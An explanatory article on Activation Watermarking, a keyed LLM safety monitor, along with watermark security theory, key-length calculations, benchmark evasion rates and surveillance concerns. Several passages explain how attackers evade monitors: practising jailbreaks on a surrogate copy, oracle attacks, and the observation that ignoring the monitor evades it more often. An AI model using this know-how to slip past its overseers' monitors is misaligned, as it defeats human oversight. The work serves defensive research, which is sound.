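# Secret-key watermarks inside AI models as a defence against attackers who know how detection works

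## What a secret key hides from an attacker who knows the detector

A digital watermark is a hidden signal in a piece of data that a matching detector can find. Digital watermarks appeared in the early 1990s, mainly to protect media against copying, according to Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*. Researchers now also put them in an AI model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in the text and images it produces, or in the values it computes along the way. Many of these schemes depend on a key, a secret random value that the defender chooses and that determines what the detector looks for. Ideally the key is the only secret, so an attacker who has read the paper and the code still can't rebuild the detector.

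Defenders want this property, for example, when they monitor large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Companies that host LLMs train them to refuse harmful requests, but determined users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. Providers therefore also run a monitor that checks prompts and responses and raises an alarm without telling the user. The monitor is often a guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Given a request for a phishing email and the finished email, it should return "unsafe".

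*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of monitoring with a guard model. A guard model is deterministic, so it always gives the same text the same label, and anyone can download the most widely used ones. An attacker can run a copy out of the provider's sight and try prompts until one draws a harmful response that the copy labels safe. The provider's guard, and every other deployment of the same guard, will then give that response the same wrong label.

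Their definition counts an attacker as adaptive if the attacker's search uses scores or verdicts from some version of the monitor, which is called a surrogate. For a public guard model, the surrogate is an exact copy. Someone who only rewrites a prompt until the chatbot stops refusing is non-adaptive, no matter how many attempts they make.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Military cryptographers met a similar problem. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over a long period. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The second requirement applies to the material part of the system, meaning the tables, code books and machines, and Kerckhoffs expressly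 excluded the key from it. He reasoned that if many people hold the equipment, any engagement involving one of them can expose it to the enemy.

In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, applied it to watermarks and added that an undisclosed algorithm is a poor thing to rely on because nobody can measure how much protection it gives. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Steganography Security* that a defender who relies on a key can restore security just by issuing a new one, while one who relies on a secret algorithm has to replace software, hardware and operators' skills.

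Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that no army should count on in a long campaign. His caution applies to watermarks inside models too, because if a model was trained to produce a signal for one particular key, changing the key means training it again.

A key should come mainly or entirely from a random number generator and have a very large number of possible values. Ke and colleagues do not count a secret detail of the procedure as a key, such as the size of the blocks a program divides an image into, even if nobody can read the hidden message without it. Such a setting has few plausible values, so an attacker can try them all.

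### The general form of a keyed detector

A keyed detector takes an input x and a key k, computes a score T_k(x), and compares the score with a threshold τ:

flag x if T_k(x) > τ

The recipe for T is public, but nobody can evaluate it for the deployed system without k. A simple example is a text watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Fernandez describes. A hash function scrambles the key and the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) into a number. That number seeds a random generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the LLM then favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, and this count is T_k(x). If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text will contain about 100 green ones, and a rule that flags 117 or more would wrongly flag about one ordinary text in a hundred.

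Other detectors work on activations (also called hidden states), the vectors of numbers that a model computes in its inner layers while it processes an input. For the word "bank" in a sentence, a layer may produce several thousand numbers that encode, among other things, whether the bank is a business or a riverside. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors. Given examples of harmful and harmless answers, it might learn a direction along which the harmful ones score high. Aremu and colleagues propose a monitor called Activation Watermarking (AWM), which also compares activations with a direction, but generates that direction from a secret key and trains the LLM to fit it.

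Even if the provider never publishes its probe, an attacker who trains another probe on similar data is likely to arrive at a similar direction, because that direction comes from how the model already represents harm, not from a secret key. A keyed watermark's direction is drawn at random, so an attacker cannot find it from data about harmful behaviour alone.

Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the base model, the whole monitoring procedure and the distribution from which the provider draws keys, and who has unlimited computing power to simulate attacks. The provider keeps secret the key and the directions derived from it. The attacker can send the deployed LLM any number of prompts but does not have its weights, which the provider has fine-tuned (trained further) with the key.

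Two rates describe how well a detector works: the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags, and the evasion rate is the share of harmful responses it misses. Raising the detection threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the evasion rate, so an evasion rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. To set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the provider scores a set of harmless responses and picks the value that only 1% of them exceed. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on how many responses the detector checks. Fernandez points out that on a platform with billions of uploads a day, even one false positive in a thousand means millions of false alarms.

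### No-box, black-box and white-box access

How well a secret key protects a detector depends on the attacker's access to that detector. With no-box access, the attacker knows the method but cannot query the deployed detector. With black-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and see the verdict or score. With white-box access, the attacker can read the detector's internals, including the key. Access to the LLM is separate. The attacker in the AWM study, for example, can query the LLM without limit but has only no-box access to the detector.

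A no-box attacker has to pick their own key, build a surrogate detector with it, search for inputs that the surrogate misses, and hope that those inputs transfer, meaning that the deployed detector misses them too. The key protects the provider to the extent that the inputs fail to transfer. The attacker never sees the deployed detector's verdicts, so they can't learn from failures, and later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first. Aremu and colleagues test only this setting and make no claim about the other two.

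An attacker stays in the no-box setting only if the provider's actions don't reveal the detector's results. A provider that suspends an account within seconds of an alarm in effect reveals them, which gives the attacker a slow form of black-box access. Copy protection in consumer electronics had the same problem more directly, because everyone who bought a player also owned a detector. Cayre and colleagues describe the resulting oracle attack, in which the attacker tests many inputs to estimate the key, then uses the estimate to produce pirated content. The designer can only make the attack require a very large number of tests.

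White-box access has been the hardest case for watermarking. Engineers long hoped for a mark that anyone could read and nobody could remove, and some tried to build one by imitating public-key cryptography, with one key to embed the mark and another to detect it. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) argues that the analogy fails because attackers who have the detection key can compute a small change that moves an item just outside the region the detector flags, with little loss of quality. Cox and colleagues knew of no working scheme and no proof that one could exist. Nearly twenty years later, Fernandez still calls public watermarks that are both secure and robust "very scarce".

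### Robustness and security, removal and forgery

Robustness means that the watermark survives changes to the item that carries it, such as compression, cropping or added noise. Security means that people without authorisation cannot read, write or remove the watermark, which in a keyed scheme depends on the key staying unknown. An attack concerns security rather than robustness if it uses knowledge about the secret key. Cayre and colleagues observe that the attacker's intention does not separate the two, because compressing an image has the same effect whether the aim is to save space or to remove the watermark.

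A monitor can fail in two ways. An attacker may work out the key direction, which is a failure of security. Or answers in some unusual style may leave only a weak signal whatever the key, so they pass the monitor even though the key is still secret, and a longer key would not help. Aremu and colleagues suspect that such answers explain why some attacks on AWM transfer from one key to another.

An attacker can try to make a marked item pass as unmarked (removal) or an unmarked item pass as marked (forgery). If the watermark shows where a text came from, removal lets machine-written text pass as human, and forgery attributes a text to a model that didn't write it. In a monitor like AWM, the mark stands for harm, so removal is evasion. Forgery would make harmless responses set off the alarm, perhaps often enough to overwhelm the people who review alerts.

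Defences against removal and forgery are largely independent. A cryptographic signature in a picture's metadata is extremely hard to forge without the private key, but a screenshot removes it. Fernandez cites a 2018 study by the company Imatag that found copyright metadata on only 3% of images on the internet. Early schemes for authenticating images were open to forgery because they put the same watermark into every picture, so an attacker could copy it from one picture to another without working out the key. Later designs made the mark depend on the picture. Cox and colleagues note that encrypting the hidden message prevents unauthorised reading and writing but does nothing to prevent removal.

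### A key drawn once and randomness drawn for every input

Aremu and colleagues present AWM as a randomised defence, and the word needs some care. The provider draws the key once, sets the threshold for that key once, and keeps both. From then on the detector is as deterministic as a guard model, and the same prompt and response always get the same score. The uncertainty lies entirely in what the attacker knows. For someone without the key, the deployed detector could be any member of an enormous family, while for the provider nothing about it is random. (The LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to different responses, but that randomness belongs to the LLM and not to the detector.)

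A detector with fresh randomness makes a new random choice for every input, such as which half of the sentences in a response to check. Even an attacker with the full source code and every stored value cannot tell in advance which half it will check. But the attacker can benefit from retrying. If the detector misses a certain harmful response 30% of the time, independently on each attempt, there is an 83% chance that it will miss it at least once in five attempts. Against a fixed key, repeating the same response gains nothing, but a response that passes once will pass every time until the provider changes the key. Kerckhoffs made much the same point about ciphers, noting that an enemy who has broken one dispatch can immediately read every later dispatch in the same key.

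The green-list watermark is a fixed-key scheme. Its lists change from token to token without fresh randomness, because the key and the preceding tokens fully determine each one. Anyone with the key can therefore reproduce them all.

### Why a watermark key is easier to defeat than an encryption key

A nearly correct key to a good cipher is useless. Two keys that differ in a single bit produce encrypted messages with nothing visibly in common, so an attacker facing an n-bit key has to find the one right value among 2^n. Cox and colleagues show that an approximate key is enough to attack a spread-spectrum watermark, which adds a faint secret pattern of n plus and minus signs to the content. Earlier experiments had shown that a guess with a correlation of 0.4 to the true pattern is enough to remove the mark and keep good quality. At that correlation, 70% of the signs agree, and a blind guess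 already gets about half of them right. The effective search space therefore shrinks from 2^n to about 2^(0.12n). For n = 256, that is around two billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly, compared with 2^256 for the cipher. The calculation covers only spread spectrum, but other detectors that tolerate changes to the content also tend to tolerate errors in the key.

*Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) measures how hard it is to guess a working watermark key. A key counts as equivalent to the true one if it detects the defender's marks almost as reliably. If a randomly drawn key is equivalent with probability P, the effective key length is −log2 P bits. For an ideal cipher, this equals the ordinary key length. Quantisation index modulation, a common watermarking method, moves values on to a grid with a secret offset. In its simplest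 form, a random guess at the offset is good enough half the time, so the effective key length is one bit.

Bas and Furon mainly study a detector that flags an item when the angle between the item and a secret direction is small enough, similar in form to the cosine comparison in AWM. With vectors of 128 numbers and a false-positive rate of one in ten thousand, faint marks gave effective key lengths above 100 bits. Stronger marks push items closer to the secret direction, where more wrong keys also detect them. For one of the two embedding methods they compared, the effective key length falls towards about 13 bits as the mark gets stronger.

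Within a single method, then, a stronger mark shortens the effective key. But robustness and security do not always conflict. Of the two methods, the one that better withstands noise also had the longer effective key. *Practical Key Length of Watermarking Systems*, by the same researchers and Cayre, did find a trade-off for spread spectrum and quantisation, so whether the two conflict seems to depend on the scheme.

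The size of the random seed also limits the effective key length. For the watermark in BOWS-2, an international contest in breaking image watermarks, Bas and Furon calculated an effective length of more than 1,050 bits from the geometry. But the program generated all its secret directions from a 128-bit seed, so the effective length was only 128 bits. That was still enough to rule out blind guessing. However, all these lengths apply only to an attacker who has never seen a marked item. In the angle-based schemes, a handful of marked items was enough to cut the effective length drastically.

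## Activation Watermarking: a monitor built on a secret direction

The angle-based detectors that Bas and Furon studied flag an item when the angle between it and a secret direction is small enough. AWM runs the same kind of test on an LLM's hidden states. The test would find nothing in an ordinary LLM, because its hidden states have no special relation to a randomly drawn direction. The provider has to create that relation by training, and most of the method concerns how to do so without degrading the model.

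Aremu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. It has about seven billion weights and, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), 28 layers.

### Training the model to follow the key direction

The key is the seed of a random number generator. The provider uses it to draw one number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution for each dimension of the hidden state. These numbers form a vector w, the key direction. Because the draws are Gaussian, w is equally likely to point in any direction. The provider also picks the layer whose hidden states it will compare with w.

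The training examples came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts with responses. Harmful responses rarely start with harmful text. For example, an answer that ends in a phishing email may open with a general remark about what makes emails persuasive, and a model that learned to raise the signal there would also raise it for ordinary writing advice. Aremu and colleagues therefore used Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that labels a response token by token, to find the first unsafe token in each harmful response, and started the marked range there. In harmless responses, the range starts at the first token.

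Fine-tuning then minimises a loss with two terms. In simplified form:

loss = D + λW, where W = −s × average of a_t cos(h_t, w)

Here h_t is the hidden state at token t, and the average runs over the marked range. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sign s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, so training raises the cosines in harmful responses and lowers them in harmless ones. Without the harmless examples, the model could make W small by turning every hidden state towards w, and the detector would flag every response.

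The weight a_t rises linearly from 0 at the onset of harm to 1 at the last token. If harm begins at token 20 of a 120-token response, token 70 counts half as much as token 120. Aremu and colleagues also tried equal weights, but the rising weights consistently gave better detection. They attribute this to later tokens being more explicitly harmful. Another reason may be that an LLM computes each hidden state from all the tokens so far, so later states reflect more harmful text.

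D is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original model, and is zero when they are identical. D therefore keeps the model's behaviour close to the original's while W changes its hidden states, and λ sets the balance between D and W. Aremu and colleagues tried values of λ from 1.5 to 7 and had the best results at 5.

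To check a response, the provider averages the cosines over its tokens:

T_k(x) = average of cos(h_t, w)

The LLM computes these hidden states anyway while it writes the response. If the average exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. The provider uses harmless responses to set a separate threshold for each key, because these responses may score differently for different directions.

Averaging over tokens can hide a small amount of harmful content. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful tokens have a cosine of 0.5 with w and all others have 0. A response of only harmful tokens scores 0.5, but one with 20 harmful tokens out of 200 scores 0.05, which may well be below the threshold. Aremu and colleagues found such misses in responses that were otherwise harmless, as well as misses where the harm came indirectly, as a story or a hypothetical case.

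### Why a random direction is hard to guess

Each hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B contains 3,584 numbers, according to *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text-editing models. In a space with that many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

We can calculate how close two random directions are to perpendicular. If we use one direction as the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length one is the vector's first coordinate. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. *ABID* (2020), a paper on estimating the dimension of data from angles, derives the same variance from the exact distribution. For d = 3,584, the standard deviation is 1/√3,584, or about 0.017, so about 95% of random pairs meet at an angle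 between 88 and 92 degrees.

Large cosines between random directions are much rarer in high dimensions than in three. In three dimensions, a random direction has a cosine above 0.1 with a fixed one 45% of the time. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the probability density of the angle θ in p dimensions is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2). A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84.3 degrees, where the sine is about 0.995. In 3,584 dimensions, this sine is raised to the power 3,582, which gives about 15 in a billion. Adding up the density over all smaller angles gives a chance of about one in a billion that the cosine is above 0.1.

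If a guess with a cosine of 0.1 were good enough for the attacker, the effective key length, in Bas and Furon's terms, would be about 30 bits. A computer can generate a billion guesses quickly, although a no-box attacker cannot tell which one works. If the attacker needs a cosine of 0.2, the chance that a guess works drops below one in 10^33, or about 110 bits. The protection against guessing therefore depends heavily on how close the guess has to be, which the number of dimensions does not determine.

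The size of the seed also limits how secret the direction is, as it did for the BOWS-2 watermark. In an experiment described below, Aremu and colleagues seeded 20 directions with the whole numbers from 0 to 19. Those seeds are fine for testing whether the detector can tell the directions apart, but a provider that used them in deployment would have no secret, because an attacker could easily guess them.

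The calculation requires only one of the two directions to be random. Hidden states are far from random, since training shapes them and similar texts produce similar ones. But the provider draws w at random without looking at them, so before fine-tuning any given hidden state will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to w. Hidden states that share a large common part will share the same small offset from zero, which the threshold accounts for.

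If a no-box attacker uses a surrogate to find wording that moves the LLM's hidden states away from the surrogate's direction and changes nothing else, the shift along the provider's direction is roughly the original shift multiplied by the cosine between the two directions. That cosine is typically about a sixtieth in size, and half the time the shift raises the real score instead of lowering it. This argument covers only changes specific to the surrogate's direction, not the unusual styles of answer that leave a weak signal under every key. In the tests with surrogates, AWM reduced the evasion rate to less than half that of the other monitors but did not bring it near zero.

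### Results against attacks that ignore the monitor

A monitor that resists adaptive attackers is of limited use if it misses more of the ordinary ones. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are only trying to get an answer, and have no copy of the monitor to practise on. Aremu and colleagues tested AWM against four families of such attacks, all of which started from harmful requests in XSTest, a public set of test prompts:

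- Jailbroken disguises the request through encodings, misspellings and similar transformations.
- DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction.
- Multilingual translates it into nine other languages.
- AutoDAN runs an automated search for text to put before the request, guided by the LLM's replies.

AutoDAN adapts to the LLM but never consults a monitor, so it counts as non-adaptive here.

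The comparison included two widely used guard models, LlamaGuard-3-8B from Meta and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B from Alibaba, and an activation probe without a key. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT classified responses by whether they gave real help with something harmful. The evasion rates for the four families count only the responses that did, so a refusal doesn't count as a success for the monitor. The table gives evasion rates at a 1% false-positive rate, with the AUROC in brackets. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

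| Test set | LlamaGuard | Qwen3Guard | Activation probe | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 0.64 (0.72) | 0.61 (0.93) | 0.33 (0.97) | 0.46 (0.93) |
| DeepInception | 0.85 (0.82) | 0.77 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.67 (0.92) |
| Multilingual | 0.66 (0.44) | 0.39 (0.92) | 0.62 (0.95) | 0.34 (0.96) |
| AutoDAN | 0.90 (0.41) | 0.88 (0.79) | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.68 (0.90) |
| BeaverTails (no jailbreak) | 0.33 (0.75) | 0.20 (0.85) | 0.27 (0.86) | 0.33 (0.88) |

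AWM had the lowest evasion rate in three of the four attack families. In the fourth, Jailbroken, the probe's rate was 13 percentage points lower than AWM's. The probe is the most informative comparison because it also reads the LLM's hidden states and differs from AWM mainly in having no key and leaving the LLM unchanged. The random direction doesn't seem to make detection harder, since AWM would then do worse than the probe in every family. One possible reason is that a probe can only use the separation between harmful and harmless text that already exists, whereas AWM's training adds some.

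Averaged over the four families, AWM still missed 54% of the harmful responses, compared with 64% for the probe, 66% for Qwen3Guard and 76% for LlamaGuard. On held-out BeaverTails examples, which contain undisguised requests, AWM missed about as many as LlamaGuard and considerably more than Qwen3Guard, even though the provider had trained it on other examples from the same collection. A provider that replaced Qwen3Guard with AWM would catch more jailbreaks but fewer undisguised harmful requests.

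The BeaverTails row also shows that the AUROC can mislead. AWM has the highest AUROC of the four monitors on BeaverTails but ties for the worst evasion rate. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no provider could use because they would flag much of the harmless traffic. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor catches only the harmful responses that score higher than 99% of harmless ones. On Multilingual, the probe and AWM differ by only 0.01 in AUROC, yet the probe misses nearly twice as many harmful responses.

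Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The unrounded evasion rates for LlamaGuard, Qwen3Guard and AWM on Multilingual match 27, 16 and 14 out of 41, which suggests a sample of 41 responses or a small multiple of it. If the sample was 41, AWM's lead over Qwen3Guard would be two responses. AWM's figures also vary between analyses. In a separate study of thresholds, Aremu and colleagues report that AWM caught 74% of Multilingual responses and 21% of DeepInception responses at the same 1%. Those results correspond to evasion rates of 0.26 and 0.79, compared with 0.34 and 0.67 in the table.

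The labels are another source of error. A guard model marked the onset of harm in the training data, and an LLM judge classified the test responses as harmful or not. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may inherit the blind spots of both. If the guard model misses a certain kind of harm, AWM gets no training signal for it, and if the judge misses it too, the evasion rate does not include those failures.

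### One direction for each policy

A monitor with a single key direction can detect that a response violated some policy, but it needs a separate direction for each policy to report which one. In this small extension of the basic method, the training loss for each example uses the direction for the policy that the example violates. To check a response, the monitor computes the response's average cosine with each direction and reports the policy whose direction gives the highest value.

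Aremu and colleagues tested this with 20 fictional people. Each had a name, a date and place of birth, a short biography and a made-up, password-like secret, and a separate policy barred the LLM from revealing each person's data. They fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples, replacing the KL term with the usual next-token prediction loss. Then they sent it 100 prompts per person, some direct and some framed as role play or hypothetical questions. The monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

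They also tested detection at a much lower false-positive rate of one harmless prompt in 10,000. Each person's direction, used as a separate detector, still caught about 80% of the prompts aimed at that person. The reliability of such a small false-positive estimate depends on how many harmless prompts were tested, since with exactly 10,000 it would rest on a single false alarm.

Random directions make this possible without being adjusted to keep them apart. In 3,584 dimensions, the closest of the 190 pairs among 20 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.05. With 1,000 directions, the closest pair would still have a cosine of only about 0.08. Overlap between directions is therefore unlikely to explain the 20% of answers that are wrong. Aremu and colleagues trace errors to prompts that produce only a weak signal in the right direction, so that the scores for other people's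 directions, or for harmless prompts, come close to the score for the right one.

The test may be easier than real policy enforcement. A response about one fictional person usually contains that person's name, which gives the model a simple cue for choosing the direction. Real policies overlap, so a phishing email may be fraud, impersonation and malware distribution at once, and reviewers could disagree about the correct label. The detection figure also doesn't apply to jailbreaks. AWM misses 34% to 68% of jailbroken responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it would miss at least as many at 0.01%, because lowering the false-positive rate means raising the threshold.

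### What the false-positive rate means for the people who review alarms

Suppose a provider's LLM gives a million harmless responses and 100 harmful ones a day. At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor raises 10,000 false alarms. If it misses 54% of the harmful responses, AWM's average miss rate over the four attack families, it also raises 46 correct alarms. About one alarm in 218 is genuine. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take around 335 hours, which is full-time work for about 42 people.

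At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the monitor raises 100 false alarms. If it catches 80% of the harmful responses, as in the test with fictional people, it also raises 80 correct ones, so nearly half of all alarms are genuine. Reviewing all 180 takes six hours. But the detection rate on jailbreaks would be lower. If it were 20%, for instance, the monitor would raise 120 alarms, one in six of them genuine, and miss 80 harmful responses.

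A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can therefore look acceptable in a paper and still raise too many false alarms for human reviewers to check. The provider could use it as a first filter before a slower automatic check, or act only on accounts with repeated alarms. Both approaches involve further decisions that the evasion rates in the table do not cover. The example also assumes that the harmless traffic resembles the responses used to set the threshold. If users start asking for something new that scores high, such as crime fiction, the false-positive rate will rise until the provider adjusts the threshold.

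### What the watermark costs

Unlike a guard model, AWM changes the LLM itself, so Aremu and colleagues compared the LLM's scores on six public benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. On four of them (general reasoning, following instructions, professional knowledge and truthfulness), the score changed by less than two percentage points, and in two cases it rose. Accuracy in mathematics fell more, from 84.2% to 77.1% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 22.4% to 19.8% on a set of harder competition problems.

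Aremu and colleagues call this a favourable trade, and suggest that small changes in the hidden states can disrupt calculations with many steps. Some users would notice the loss. On GSM8K, whose questions have nothing to do with harm, the share of wrong answers rises from 15.8% to 22.9%, an increase of almost half. A larger model may cope better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost half a point on the instruction-following benchmark, compared with two points for the smaller one, and its AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.98 on the four attack families. The larger model's scores on the mathematics benchmarks would be a more useful comparison.

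The damage depends on the settings. Aremu and colleagues trained 72 versions of the model, combining three layers (6, 14 and 23), three learning rates, four values of λ and the two ways of weighting tokens. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, moved the model further from the original and lowered its benchmark scores without reliably improving detection. Detection sometimes improved on Jailbroken and DeepInception, especially when the watermark was in an early layer, but it got worse on Multilingual.

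AWM worked best with the lowest learning rate and layer 23, about four fifths of the way through the model. Deep layers represent more of a text's meaning and less of its surface form, which Aremu and colleagues think makes it easier to tie the watermark to real harm. A signal tied to surface form would do little to catch a harmful request written in Swahili or disguised with misspellings. They compared layers and learning rates on the same attack families that appear in the main results, so AWM may look slightly better in those results than it would on new attacks.

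AWM adds almost no computation when in use. With K directions and hidden states of d numbers, the monitor performs about K × d multiplications per token. For 20 policies on the 7B model, that is about 72,000, while the LLM itself needs roughly seven billion per token, about 100,000 times as many. A separate guard model of similar size needs its own memory and roughly doubles the computation, because it has to process the whole text again. Some providers run a guard twice for each request, once on the prompt and once on the response.

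The method takes more work at the start and at every change of key, when the model must be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the 7B model took about four hours on a single graphics processor, which is short enough to repeat. The largest commercial models would need far more computation, and the provider would also have to test each new version before release, because the fine-tuning that installs a new key can damage the model's abilities in new ways. Adding a policy also requires training, so a provider cannot respond to a new kind of misuse just by drawing another direction.

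### Covert monitoring of users

Aremu and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. AWM works out of users' sight, and a provider could use the same technique to enforce rules that users would dispute if they knew of them. Without clear disclosure, they write, hidden detection risks becoming "opaque surveillance". They reply that AWM is one component of a larger system, which must also provide transparency, due process and oversight, and that much depends on how the provider sets thresholds, what it logs and how it responds to alarms. But nothing in the method makes a provider meet these requirements. A provider could check a direction for criticism of a government with as little computation as one for phishing, and an outsider who inspected the responses would have no obvious way to notice it.

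Two of AWM's designers returned to surveillance in a later paper on text and image watermarks, *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026). If a provider gives every account its own key, anyone who holds the detectors and the list of keys can trace a text or picture to an account, even when the watermark contains no identifying message. The researchers simulated 16 accounts with each of 12 watermarking methods. With every method, they traced at least 96% of the outputs to the right account, at a false-positive rate of 1% per key. An authority given this access for a single investigation could keep using it afterwards on everything those accounts published anywhere. The researchers want limits on how closely keys correspond to individual accounts, how long that correspondence lasts and who may use the detector.

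AWM carries less of this risk. Its signal is in the hidden states, which stay on the provider's computers, so nobody can use it to trace a text across the internet. In that respect it resembles the provider's ordinary conversation logs, which already show who asked for what. But it also lets the provider sort all of those conversations by topic with little computation, at a scale human readers could not manage.

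Only the key has to stay secret for AWM to work. A provider could therefore announce that it monitors conversations, publish the list of policies and explain how users can appeal, without helping an attacker guess the direction. A provider that refuses to disclose these things would need a reason other than protecting the key.

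## Activation Watermarking tested against attackers who know the method

The attacker in the AWM study knows everything about the method except the key, and can query the deployed LLM without limit but can't query its detector. Aremu and colleagues treat an attack as a game that ends with the first harmful response. The attacker wins if the monitor misses that response and loses if it raises an alarm. This makes unlimited queries less useful, because testing whether a prompt works on the deployed LLM also gives the monitor a chance to catch it. Real attackers have it easier in one respect, because they can often open a new account after losing one.

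### Practising on a copy with a different key

The attacker builds a surrogate of AWM by picking a key and fine-tuning a copy of the base model with it. Aremu and colleagues ran AutoDAN's automated search against this surrogate. A candidate prompt earned a reward of 1 if the surrogate LLM gave a harmful response and the surrogate detector missed it, and 0 otherwise. The search built each new round from candidates with a reward of 1. The attacker then sent the successful prompts to the deployed LLM, whose detector used a different key. Fine-tuning takes about four hours on one graphics processor and the search about 14, so one person could mount the attack in a day.

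At a 1% false-positive rate, these prompts evaded AWM at a rate of 0.37 ± 0.11. The same kind of attack evaded LlamaGuard, Qwen3Guard and the activation probe at rates between 0.79 and 0.93. AWM's evasion rate was less than half that of each of the others, but at the upper end of its range, 0.48, it would be more than half.

Across the three monitors without a key, between 7% and 21% of the attacks failed, although in theory an attacker with an exact copy of a guard model should evade it every time. The likely reason is that the LLM picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that led to an undetected response on the attacker's computer may lead to a different response on the provider's. Perhaps a similar share of attacks would have failed against AWM even if the attacker had guessed the key.

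In another experiment, Aremu and colleagues built prompts against each of several keys. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful response and evaded that key's detector, then tried them on detectors with other keys. The evasion rates for mismatched keys ranged from 0.24 to 0.59. The researchers used 200 harmful prompts per key. If each rate rests on about that many, chance would move a true rate of 0.4 by only about seven percentage points in either direction, so some keys do seem to resist attacks better than others. A provider could therefore train with several keys and deploy the most resistant one. Choosing the best of 16 would shorten the effective key by at most four bits, a negligible loss for a 128-bit seed.

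Aremu and colleagues also built attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and sent them unchanged to the watermarked Qwen model. The success rates were very low:

| Attack family | Success rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 4.6% |
| DeepInception | 0.2% |
| Multilingual | 13.2% |
| AutoDAN | 0.5% |

These figures look too low to be evasion rates in the usual sense, since the same four families evade AWM 34% to 68% of the time when the attacker ignores the monitor. They are probably the share of all prompts that succeeded, with prompts that Qwen refused or answered harmlessly counted in the total. A prompt that works on Mistral may not work on Qwen, and then the monitor has nothing to detect. The test also restricts the attacker more than the threat model does, because an attacker who knows that the base model is Qwen has no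 reason to practise on Mistral.

### Why ignoring the detector seems to work better

AutoDAN evaded AWM at a rate of 0.68 when it did not account for the monitor. An attacker who spends a day practising on a surrogate therefore seems to do much worse than one who doesn't practise. For the other three monitors, evasion rates rose with practice, as expected, from 0.75–0.90 to 0.79–0.93.

Attackers who know the method can choose not to use that knowledge. Anyone who had read these results would skip the surrogate and run ordinary AutoDAN, so a provider should plan for a rate of 0.68 rather than 0.37. At that rate, AWM still does better than the other monitors, but its lead over the best of them shrinks from 42 percentage points to 11. A better attack than those Aremu and colleagues tried could exceed 0.68, since there is no proven upper limit.

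The drop from 0.68 to 0.37 probably has little to do with the key. If evading the surrogate is unrelated to evading the deployed key, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular, practised prompts should evade the deployed detector about as often as unpractised ones. If some responses leave a weak signal under every key, practice selects for those responses, and practised prompts should evade it more often. Neither assumption explains a drop of 31 percentage points, which is almost three times the stated spread. The two rates more likely describe different kinds of responses.

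How Aremu and colleagues chose the samples supports this. For the 0.68, they used prompts that had drawn a harmful response from the base model, before the watermark training. The fine-tuned LLM may answer some of those prompts more mildly, and if the monitor then rightly raises no alarm, the result still counts as a miss. The searches also scored candidates differently. Ordinary AutoDAN checks the response for certain patterns, while the adaptive version rewards only responses that count as harmful. The adaptive search may therefore find prompts that draw more explicit answers, which carry a stronger watermark.

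A fair comparison would send both sets of prompts to the same deployed LLM, keep only the responses that a judge labels harmful, and report both rates for the same keys.

The choice between the two rates matters most when an attacker needs several answers. If each response is independent of the others, the chance that five harmful responses in a row all escape detection is the evasion rate raised to the fifth power:

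| Monitor and attack | Evasion rate | Five undetected in a row |
|---|---|---|
| AWM, after practice on a surrogate | 0.37 | 0.7% |
| AWM, attacker ignores the monitor | 0.68 | 15% |
| Best of the other monitors, after practice | 0.79 | 31% |
| Worst of the other monitors, after practice | 0.93 | 70% |

At an evasion rate of 0.37, about one such attacker in 140 succeeds, and at 0.68 about one in seven. These figures assume that each request evades the monitor independently, which favours the provider. Someone who wants five parts of one plan will probably ask for all of them in the same style, and if that style leaves a weak signal, the monitor may miss all five. At the extreme, if the monitor catches either all five or none, an evasion rate of 0.37 gives the attacker a 37% chance of success instead of 0.7%.

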